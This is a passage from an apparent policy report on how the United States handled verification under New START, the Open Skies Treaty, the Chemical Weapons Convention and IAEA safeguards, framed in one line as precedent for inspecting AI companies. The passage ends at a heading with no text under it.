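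New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the two governments could extend it once, by up to five years. In October 2020 the Trump administration offered one more year if both countries froze their whole nuclear arsenals. Vladimir Putin indicated that he would accept if the United States added no further verification conditions, and Trump's national security adviser rejected those terms. Joe Biden then agreed to the full five years without conditions, two days before the deadline.

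### The suspension of 2023

Inspections had stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian teams again, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). But when the United States tried to send its own team in August, Russia refused to let it in.

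Moscow argued that US travel restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine kept Russian inspectors from reaching American bases, giving Washington a one-sided advantage. The complaint would have been fair if inspection rights were unequal, but Russia never tested whether they were. The US Department of State says that Russia had not given notice of an inspection since February 25, 2020, and that Washington repeatedly told Moscow its inspectors could come. The two sides arranged to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia canceled the meeting the day before it was due to start.

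In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. On February 21 Putin announced he was suspending the treaty, citing hostile Western actions. Russia's Foreign Ministry also accused the United States of breaking the numerical limits, which Washington denied. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to keep its forces within the limits. Russia did not use its right to withdraw on three months' notice, and the United States maintained that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound.

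International law lets a state respond to a violation with countermeasures, which means withholding something it would otherwise owe in order to bring the other side back into compliance. They have to be proportionate and reversible. The United States took four:

- From March 30, 2023, it withheld its twice-yearly database from Russia, although in May it published its overall totals.
- From June 1 it stopped sending notifications about missiles and launchers. It continued to announce missile launches and major exercises, which two older agreements required.
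- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews, refused new ones, and canceled the clearance for their planes.
- It stopped providing telemetry.

About ten months after Russia turned away an American inspection team, the United States closed its own bases to Russian inspectors in response. It offered to reopen them if Russia returned to compliance, and it continued to observe the limits on its forces. Under reciprocity, each side accepts a burden because the other accepts a comparable one, and here the United States dropped a burden because Russia had dropped its own. The United States does not seem to have been using Russia's refusal as an excuse to escape inspection, though by then the inspections no longer had any value to it unless Russia resumed its side.

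The loss of inspections left Washington less certain about Russia's warhead numbers. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times, and the department could no longer tell whether it had. The department added that renewed inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. Satellites could still rule out a large buildup, but they could not replace on-site warhead counts.

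### Expiry and the talks that followed

In September 2023 the Biden administration offered to discuss a successor to New START without preconditions, and Russia reportedly declined that December. On September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The United States had not replied when the treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026. Later that day Trump rejected the idea and called for experts to negotiate a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, Reuters, 2026). He also said that New START was "badly negotiated" and was being "grossly" violated, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

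The treaty expired because it allowed only one extension and Biden had used it, not because Washington decided to end it. Washington did refuse Putin's offer, but that is weak evidence of its attitude to inspection, since Putin proposed to keep the numerical limits without the verification or the agreed definitions. Lewis and Stein pointed out that under such a deal Russia could do more or less what it liked, and the United States probably could too. For example, American submarines might go to sea with more warheads without the Russians knowing.

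American officials later denied reports of a six-month handshake deal to stay within the limits. By late September, though, there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders cannot see extra warheads on existing missiles.

The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement over who should join. The United States wants to include China, which has refused because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia has answered that Britain and France should then join as well. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin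 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration gave no time frame and did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin told reporters afterward that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also criticized the International Criminal Court and said that state officials should have immunity from it.

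In one possible sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped their buildup, and that this would be hard for him. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it might bring a detailed discussion closer, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, Kommersant reported. In early December 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, and neither had inspectors checking the other's.

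## Foreign surveillance flights over the United States under the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed planes with cameras over one another's territory. The INF Treaty and New START confined Russian inspectors to sites on an agreed list, but under Open Skies Russia could photograph any point in the United States. The treaty was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare in secret and to show governments without satellites what their neighbors' armies were doing, but it did not limit any weapons.

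### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty

In July 1955 President Eisenhower offered to let unarmed Soviet planes make unlimited surveillance flights over the United States if American planes could do the same over the Soviet Union. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) recounts that the American public loved the idea and that Eisenhower's approval ratings rose to some of the highest of his presidency. The Soviet government rejected the offer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), it regarded overflights as espionage and believed the United States had more to gain. It was probably right about the second point, since the Soviet Union was much more secretive.

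President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to all of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, to test whether Moscow was serious about openness. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in Helsinki on March 24, 1992. The Senate approved it with no opposing votes, and the United States ratified it in November 1993. But the treaty could not take effect until every country that had to accept eight or more flights a year had ratified it, and *The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2000) reported that Russia and Belarus were holding it up. In the meantime the signatories flew practice flights. In April 1997 a Ukrainian An-30 became the first military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the United States, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that helped run the flights. The treaty took effect on January 1, 2002, and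 Russia made the first official flights that August, over Britain and Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*.

Both superpowers had spy satellites by 1989, so the United States gave up fairly little under the treaty. In 1992 experts told senators that neither Washington nor Moscow would learn much beyond what it could already see from space. Woolf (2019), in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, recalls that senators worried less about Russia than about members without satellites, and about pictures leaking to outsiders. Still, only five years earlier Washington had refused to let Soviet inspectors choose their own sites. It probably accepted the flights because a plane can photograph roofs and runways but not the inside of a building.

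### A Russian flight from notice to photographs

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) set the number of flights each member had to accept per year. The United States had to accept 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, which counted as one party. No country could claim the right to make more flights than it had to accept. Members divided up the flights every year, and the first division gave four flights over the United States to Russia and none to any other country.

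Before Russia could use a type of aircraft, the other members had the right to help certify it and its sensors. The treaty allowed still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, all of kinds that any member could buy. It limited their ground resolution, which is the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate. The limit was 30 centimeters for cameras, enough to tell a tank from a truck, 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. A camera sees finer detail from lower down, so the experts certifying it set a minimum height for its use. A camera that resolved 30 centimeters from 2,000 meters would resolve about 15 centimeters from 1,000 meters, so the crew could not use it below 2,000 meters. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting radio signals.

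Russia had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its plane landed in the United States. The notice identified the aircraft and crew and gave the flight's approximate distance, but not its route. On the way in, the plane's cameras were blocked by covers that could be removed only from outside. American officials checked the covers on arrival and could then inspect the aircraft so thoroughly that Bell and Wier describe them as all but taking it apart. The United States could also insist that Russia use an American plane.

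Once at the airfield, the Russians submitted a mission plan with the exact route at least 24 hours before takeoff. The Americans had four hours to accept it or propose changes. A flight from Washington's Dulles airport could cover up to 4,900 kilometers, but the plane could not circle over one place or cross its own path. The Russians had to finish within 96 hours of their scheduled arrival in the country, and air traffic controllers had to give them priority over ordinary traffic. Two American monitors and an interpreter flew with them, plus another monitor for each sensor control station.

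The crew could not transmit pictures during the flight. Afterward, officials from both countries watched as the film was sealed in containers. The United States received a copy of every picture, and any other treaty member could buy one. The United States therefore knew exactly which pictures Russia had taken of its bases, which it could not know when Russia used satellites.

### No closed areas

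American officials could object to a route because of bad weather or an unusable airfield, or because the plan broke the treaty's rules. But no change they proposed could stop the Russians from observing any point on American territory. Where live firing or other dangers had closed the airspace, the United States had to suspend the activity or offer another altitude, route or time. The treaty had no national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state keep chosen sites out of an inspection regime. Such a clause would have let every government hide the military activity that the flights were meant to observe. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) attributes the ban on exclusions to the United States, which it says was thinking of the Soviet Union's vast closed areas and forgot that the ban would apply to America too.

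To protect its secrets, the host had to rely on the resolution limit, which kept technical details out of the pictures, and the 72 hours' notice, which gave a base time to stop a sensitive exercise. On August 9, 2017, a Russian Tu-154 flew over Washington with American permission and took photographs from low altitude near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon, in airspace that had been mostly off-limits since the attacks of September 2001. The same plane flew over California, Nevada, New Mexico, Kansas and Texas that year, according to the tracking service Flightradar24.

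### Who flew more

The United States used the treaty much more than Russia did. The BBC's *US-Russia surveillance flights treaty under threat* reports 196 American flights over Russia between 2002 and 2016, and 71 Russian flights over the United States, or just under five a year. In the later years, Russia made between four and nine flights a year and the United States made between 14 and 16. The Russian Foreign Ministry put the ratio of American to Russian flights nearer two to one.

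The American total probably includes flights shared with allies. The researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt counted only 112 missions by American Open Skies planes from 2002 to 2019, about half of them shared, according to an article reposted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*. The United States did not carry the heavier burden on any of these counts. Russia received more than 500 flights from all members combined, although it flew most of its own missions over Europe.

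### Kaliningrad, Georgia and Hawaii

The dispute that ended American membership began over Kaliningrad, a small part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that from 2012 to 2014 foreign planes zigzagged over the region for up to 1,600 kilometers and disrupted its only international airport. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometers. It said this was still enough to reach any point in the region and compared the limit to the separate flight distance for Alaska. The comparison is weak because all the members agreed to the Alaska distance in the treaty, whereas Russia imposed the Kaliningrad limit by itself. Woolf concluded that the limit contradicted the treaty but did not prevent others from observing military activity in Kaliningrad.

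Russia also banned flights within ten kilometers of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty barred flights that close to the border of any country outside the treaty, and Russia, unlike the United States, considered the regions independent countries. Georgia in turn refused Russian flights. The dispute blocked agreement on the yearly quotas, so there were no regular flights anywhere in 2018. In September 2019 Russia stopped a US-Canadian flight from passing over a large military exercise, saying the airspace was unsafe. This was arguably the most serious refusal, since a country worried about surprise attack would most want to see large exercises. Russia offered other dates, which the United States and Canada declined.

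The United States answered the Russian limits with its own. In 2017 it limited flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometers and stopped Russian crews from resting overnight at two air bases they had used. According to Bell and Wier, it also limited flights over the missile interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska. Russia complained that the Hawaii limit was also a violation, since by its calculation the treaty guaranteed at least 1,160 kilometers. Although the flight limits were retaliatory, they covered the Pacific Fleet and a missile defense base, which a national security exclusion would have protected.

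Russia and the United States settled some complaints in 2016. Russia lifted its limits on flights over Chechnya, and the United States opened all its island territories to flights after repeated Russian requests, according to Riddle, a website on Russian affairs. This suggests that the United States had not fully complied with the requirement to open its whole territory during the treaty's first 14 years in force.

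### Digital cameras and infrastructure

As film became scarce, Russia switched to digital cameras for its flights, and some people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies feared that these would make up for weaknesses in its satellites. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, told Congress in February 2015 that the treaty was "designed for a different era." The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015) notes that some other senior defense officials did not seem to share his view. In September 2018 the United States blocked approval of a new Russian plane with digital cameras, then relented within months. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo later accused Russia of photographing American infrastructure to help it aim precision weapons.

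The new cameras had to meet the same 30-centimeter limit as the old ones, and commercial satellites already took sharper pictures. The treaty also let members photograph airports, railways and factories, and Russia replied that American planes did so over Russia. Some critics called the flights useless because anyone could buy satellite pictures. Bell and Wier point out that those critics could not easily also call the blurrier Russian pictures dangerous. But Bell and Wier defend the American flights partly because planes choose their routes more freely than satellites and arrive with less warning, and Russian planes flying over the United States had the same advantages. Stewart offered to explain his concern only in a closed hearing, so outsiders cannot judge how much Russia gained.

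### The case for staying

Supporters of the treaty argued mainly that it helped American allies. Most members had no observation satellites, and George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, called the flights "their only means" of getting timely pictures to settle security concerns. The German research institute SWP also argued that national satellites could not replace the flights. Washington could have shared its own satellite pictures, but it rarely shares the most secret ones, and Bell and Wier thought many allies would distrust American intelligence after its false claims about Iraq. Open Skies pictures had a known time, place and source, and governments could show them in public.

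In 2014 Ukraine invited flights along its border to watch Russian troops on the other side, and in December 2018 it hosted another after Russia attacked Ukrainian ships. In a 2018 letter to Congress, Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, cited the treaty's benefits to allies and asked for new planes. The two American planes were nearly 60 years old and had completed only 64 percent of their scheduled flights over Russia in 2017. Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted to leave the treaty, considered the planes a waste of money because American satellites took similar or better pictures. He may well have been right about the United States alone, but his argument left out what allies without satellites would lose.

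### Withdrawal

The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on May 22, 2020, citing Russian violations, and the withdrawal took effect on November 22. Shah (2020) reported in *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* that European allies were dismayed. The United States gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, so the legal dispute was domestic, over a requirement to give Congress 120 days' notice first. In a letter posted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, senior Senate Democrats told Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper that they had broken the law. The Office of Legal Counsel called the requirement unconstitutional in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), dated September 22, four months after the administration gave notice. The Justice Department did not publish the opinion until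 December, after the United States had left the treaty.

If the administration had told Congress on May 22 and waited the required 120 days, it could not have notified the other members until September 19, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021. Joe Biden, who had opposed leaving during his campaign, would have been president by then and could probably have canceled it.

In April 2021 the Biden administration told allies that rejoining the treaty could "send the wrong message to Russia" while Russian violations continued, and on May 27 it told Moscow that the United States would not return. The Air Force retired both of its Open Skies planes. The decision reflected more than one administration's impulse, but it is hard to see it as a response to an unbearable burden. Under the third test, the United States tolerated Russian flights through years of tension over Ukraine,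 and it had used the treaty more than Russia had. It left over violations that limited its access but did not end that access.

Russia had already begun to leave. In April 2020 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, had warned that NATO members would pass pictures of Russia to the United States after it stopped accepting Russian flights. In January 2021 Moscow announced that it planned to withdraw, and Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on June 7 (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). The withdrawal took effect that December, leaving 32 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. They could still fly over one another but no longer over Russia, the country most of them had wanted to watch.

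## Destroying chemical weapons and opening chemical plants to inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors go inside American factories, which Open Skies let Russian planes photograph only from above. The convention took effect on April 29, 1997, and has more than 190 members. They promise never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and never to help anyone else do so. They may not use tear gas or other riot control agents as a method of warfare. They must also destroy the chemical weapons they have, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of such weapons in war, and when the United States joined it in 1975, it kept the right to retaliate with them.

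The ban covers any toxic chemical, including ones nobody has invented yet, unless a member has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that suits that purpose. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) describes three lists, or schedules, that determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard agent, and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in small quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War.

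The inspectors work for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, not for a rival government. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru 2006) points out that OPCW monitoring reaches further into private business than monitoring under any earlier arms treaty. That makes it the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies.

### Three kinds of inspection

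Inspectors continuously monitor the destruction of chemical weapons, in person and with instruments. They also visit the sites where weapons are stored before destruction and the factories that once made them.

Inspectors make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants that handle enough of the relevant chemicals. They check that a plant's activities match what its government declared.

A challenge inspection can take place anywhere in a member's territory. A member that suspects another should first ask it for an explanation, which the other must give within ten days. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can cancel a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The host has no right to refuse, but under managed access it may put away papers, cover equipment, or offer inspectors a random selection of rooms.

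No challenge inspection had taken place by mid-1999, as the arms control analyst Amy Smithson noted in *Still Rudderless*, and none is known to have taken place since. The United States has had reasons to request one. In August 2003, the State Department accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of activities inconsistent with the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials said a challenge inspection would probably fail to find hidden weapons and might falsely clear the inspected country. This worry is reasonable but applies to nearly every challenge inspection, and Washington had once wanted these inspections to be the center of the treaty.

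### Washington's proposal and its retreat

In 1984 George H. W. Bush, then vice president, went to Geneva to present a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes that the proposal shocked other governments because the superpowers did not yet allow each other even routine inspections. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. The United States then softened its position, much as it had in the INF talks. In July 1991 it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a text that gave the inspected country much more control over what inspectors could see.

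The Senate Foreign Relations Committee describes the move to managed access as a search for common ground after some people objected to such intrusive inspections. This account is accurate but omits that Washington was one of the governments asking for softer terms. The retreat was smaller than the one in 1987, because inspectors could still demand to visit any site and the new terms limited only what they could see there.

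### The Senate's 28 conditions

In September 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approving the treaty with seven conditions and 11 declarations, but supporters withdrew it because they were unsure they had the votes. Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, had warned senators against "illusory" arms deals. By the following April the White House and senators from both sides had agreed on 28 conditions, and Dole had endorsed the treaty. The Senate then voted down five more conditions that would have kept the president from ratifying it, including demands that Russia and several hostile states join first, and approved the treaty with seven votes more than it needed.

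Most of the 28 conditions concern policy and paperwork. The U.S. Senate (1997) demanded annual reports on other countries' compliance and better defenses against chemical attack, and it required the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently after determining that a violation threatened national security. It also declared that the treaty was in the American interest only if every member complied strictly, as judged "by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply."

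Some conditions reduced what the United States would do or pay:

- Condition 18 bars anyone from sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory.
- Condition 22 caps annual dues to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation. The cap was not yet a constraint in 2004, when the American share was about $19 million.
- Condition 16 withholds half the dues if an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and the OPCW does not waive that person's legal immunity, unless the company is satisfied in some other way.
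- Condition 26 lets American forces use tear gas against combatants in some peacekeeping operations. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* calls this a gray area, given the treaty's ban on tear gas as a method of warfare.
- Condition 28 requires a search warrant whenever the owner of a site refuses to let inspectors in.

The treaty does not allow reservations to its main articles. The Senate asserted a constitutional right to make them anyway but, according to the Arms Control Association, did not use it.

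### How inspectors enter an American plant

Congress set conditions on inspections in the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998). For a routine visit, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons notifies the State Department, which must give the plant's owner written notice within six hours or as soon as possible after that. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for unrelated violations.

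The owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason." The government then has to ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. The OPCW must choose Schedule 3 plants by a weighted random draw. Warrants can allow no more than one routine visit a year to each of these plants, and no more than 20 a year nationwide to Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals combined. Once a judge has issued the warrant, it is illegal to obstruct the inspectors.

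If the owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard, and a judge could then keep the inspectors out. The treaty requires the host country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches, but the host may not use those rules to hide a violation.

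Inspectors generally cannot see a company's financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent records unless the treaty requires it. The owner decides who takes any samples. A company can sue the United States if an inspector takes its trade secrets, and once the company presents a basic case, the government has to disprove it. The law imposes sanctions of at least ten years on foreigners who help leak such secrets and at least five years on countries that do. By late 2003, nobody had been prosecuted for an unlawful disclosure.

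Section 307 goes further than any of this. It lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. Washington had insisted on keeping this kind of national security exclusion out of Open Skies. The exclusion has force only in American law, and the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no right to deny an inspection, so a president who used Section 307 would probably put the United States in breach.

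### Were the exemptions the price of 67 votes?

Smithson argues that the exemptions encourage every other member to block inspections on the same grounds. A cheater could cite national security to keep inspectors out, or insist on testing its own samples. José Bustani, who headed the OPCW, warned of serious damage, and two governments told him they would copy the American rule on samples. Smithson also objects to a clause that does not require plants to declare mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 percent.

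Defenders of these protections usually argue that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without them. This is plausible for the 28 conditions, because supporters lacked the votes with the shorter list of 1996 and got them with the longer one, although Dole's change of mind also helped. If eight more senators had voted no, the treaty would have failed. The warrant rules are also well justified on separate grounds, because the Constitution would have required similar rules anyway.

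The defense does not apply to Section 307, which lets the president refuse inspections and was not one of the 28 conditions. The Senate added it in May 1997, a month after approving the treaty, to an implementing bill that needed only an ordinary majority in each house. Unless supporters had privately promised it beforehand, it won no votes for ratification. The chemical industry had not asked for it either. Some Clinton administration officials called it harmless boilerplate that no president would use. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that in that case it would only give other countries an excuse to do the same.

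No president is known to have used Section 307, but there have been no challenge inspections and so little occasion to use it. The sampling rule is a more immediate problem because American laboratories would test American samples, and Washington would be unlikely to trust a country it suspected of cheating to do the same. Both provisions fit Ignatieff's description of exemptionalism well. They do not undermine the whole treaty, because routine inspections and the monitoring of destruction continue despite them.

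The United States was also a difficult host at first. Smithson, who relied partly on anonymous interviews with people with firsthand knowledge of the inspections, reports that American escorts once refused to lend inspectors a power adapter, or let them buy one, because it was not on the approved equipment list. More seriously, the United States would not let inspectors weigh its large containers of chemical agent. It cited safety, but officials privately admitted that the weights would reveal errors in the American declaration. Russia and South Korea then repeated American arguments when they sought to limit the tagging and sampling of their own weapons.

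The United States also failed to declare its chemical industry on time. Congress was slow to pass the 1998 law, and the agencies then argued over who would do what. Several governments, including France, Germany and China, threatened to stop inspections of their own plants until the Americans declared theirs. Inspections of American industry began in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now says in *About the CWC* that it aims to demonstrate American compliance while protecting business secrets and keeping companies' costs down.

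### Nine sites

The American stockpile originally held about 31,500 tons of chemical agent, or 28,600 metric tons, in rockets, shells, mines, bombs and bulk containers. The Army had destroyed a small part of it before the treaty took effect. Only Russia had a larger stockpile, with at least 40,000 metric tons.

| Site | Agent, in American tons (rounded) | Main method | Last agent destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
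| Johnston Atoll, Pacific | 2,000 | Incineration | 2000 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | 1,600 | Neutralization | 2005 |
| Newport, Indiana | 1,300 | Neutralization | 2008 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 3,900 | Incineration | 2010 |
| Anniston, Alabama | 2,300 | Incineration | 2011 |
| Umatilla, Oregon | 3,700 | Incineration | 2011 |
| Tooele, Utah | 13,600 | Incineration | 2012 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | 2,600 | Neutralization | 2023 |
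| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 520 | Neutralization | 2023 |

At the incineration sites, machines took the weapons apart, drained them and burned the agent and explosives in separate furnaces. Neutralization breaks down the agent by mixing it with hot water or a caustic solution. This leaves a large volume of hazardous liquid that also needs treatment, and people near the sites worried about where it would go. Neutralization was simpler in Maryland and Indiana, where the agent was stored only in bulk containers. In Colorado and Kentucky, the Army first had to remove the agent from munitions.

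Congress banned moving chemical weapons across state lines, so the Army had to build a destruction plant at each site. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the whole program to cost at most $2 billion. By 2002 the estimate had risen to $23.7 billion, and the final cost was roughly $40 billion.

### The missed deadlines

Members had to destroy 1 percent of their weapons within three years of the treaty's start, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. The OPCW could extend the last deadline, but not past April 29, 2012. Negotiators included the extension clause with Russia's troubles in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States needed it too. In October 2003 Washington asked to move its 45 percent deadline to December 2007, eight months after the original deadline for destroying everything. The other members agreed,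 accepting that it was making a good-faith effort. In 2006 the United States requested the full extension to 2012 and admitted that it did not expect to meet that deadline either.

The early delays came mostly from the incinerators. An outside audit for the Pentagon in 1998 found that every site had less than a 5 percent chance of finishing on time. The plant on Johnston Atoll worked much more slowly than planned, old weapons were in worse condition than expected, and environmental and emergency planning rules tightened. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also blamed frequent changes of leadership and confused responsibilities.

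Local opposition contributed more to the missed 2012 deadline. People living near the Kentucky depot feared toxic smoke and campaigned for years against an incinerator. In 1996 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives, which the Pentagon later adopted in Kentucky and Colorado, and the Senate's Condition 27 made the search for safer methods one of its terms for the treaty. All the incineration sites finished before the 2012 deadline, although the Army had forecast that they would run past 2014. The remaining 10 percent of the original stockpile was at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky, where the new plants had not yet started work. The Pentagon was also partly to blame because it had held back money for both plants in the mid-2000s.

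The treaty contributed to the conflict between speed and safety. It told members to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment, and it banned quick disposal by burial, dumping at sea or burning in open pits. The legal scholar David Koplow (2012), in *Train Wreck*, acknowledges the tension but concludes that missing the final deadline was still a material breach, a violation of one of the treaty's essential terms. He finds no bad faith and little military significance in the remaining weapons, but he rejects the available legal excuses, such as impossibility. The Senate's standard, which judged performance rather than effort, leads to the same conclusion.

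In December 2011 the treaty's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the countries that would miss the deadline continue destroying their weapons under inspection, with detailed plans and regular progress reports. The decision imposed no penalty and did not formally declare a violation. Koplow credits American diplomacy and openness about the delay for this leniency, but thinks Washington should have publicly admitted the breach to show that treaty deadlines apply to it too. Russia's own delay probably also helped, since punishing both countries would have meant confronting the two largest owners of chemical weapons while they were destroying them.

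Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on July 7, 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. The United States kept spending billions of dollars to fulfill its promise even after the other members had made clear that they would not punish it for being late. But the treaty was not the only thing requiring the work, so this is not strong evidence under the third test.

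### What the treaty added to the 1985 law

Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, after the Pentagon declared about 90 percent of it obsolete. American law set a deadline of the end of 2004, which the Senate replaced with the treaty's deadline of April 2007. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Reagan and Bush, wrote in *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security* that "we give up nothing" by joining. He was largely right about the old weapons, though he was arguing for ratification and had reason to play down the sacrifice.

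He was less right about what the United States might have kept. It worked on binary weapons until the early 1990s. In these weapons, two less dangerous chemicals mix to form nerve agent on the way to the target. Its 1990 agreement with Moscow, which never took effect, would have let each side keep 5,000 tons of agent. The two governments also wanted the worldwide treaty to let them keep 500 tons each for at least eight years while they saw who joined. Many other countries objected. After the Gulf War of 1991, Bush dropped the plan and promised to give up even retaliation with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. The treaty therefore probably turned a large reduction into a complete ban, though the war had also convinced the administration that it could do without the weapons.

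Inspection was a bigger change, because the 1985 law did not require the Army to let foreigners watch it destroy weapons, or require private companies to open their plants to them. The burden was still smaller than it might seem, since the chemical industry's main trade association had helped design the inspections, called their demands "reasonable and acceptable" and lobbied for ratification. This may be a case of the selection effect, because an industry that makes no chemical weapons gives up little by letting inspectors confirm that.

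## International safeguards on American civilian nuclear plants

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which puts the same ban on every member, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives the United States better terms than most. The treaty took effect in March 1970 and recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate toward disarmament. The non-nuclear states must also accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their civilian programs. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. The United States accepted some safeguards voluntarily, though the NPT does not require it to accept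 any.

### Why Washington volunteered

In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany and Italy, objected to one-sided safeguards. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history printed with the text of the agreement, they feared a disadvantage against American competitors, who would not face inspections. Inspectors might interrupt work at a plant, and foreigners with access to its buildings and records might learn trade secrets.

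By the end of the year the dispute threatened to keep major industrial countries out of the treaty. On December 2 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with winning over the main holdouts, and West Germany and Japan said publicly at the time that the offers were important to them.

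The IAEA had already inspected some American reactors. *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*, by David Hanks of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian nuclear plants, lists four that were inspected under a 1962 agreement. Those visits served mainly to train inspectors and test their methods.

The IAEA could not afford to inspect every plant covered by Johnson's offer. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and West Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed this. The countries that had complained about unequal treatment therefore agreed early on that most American plants would not receive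 full inspections.

### How the 1977 agreement works

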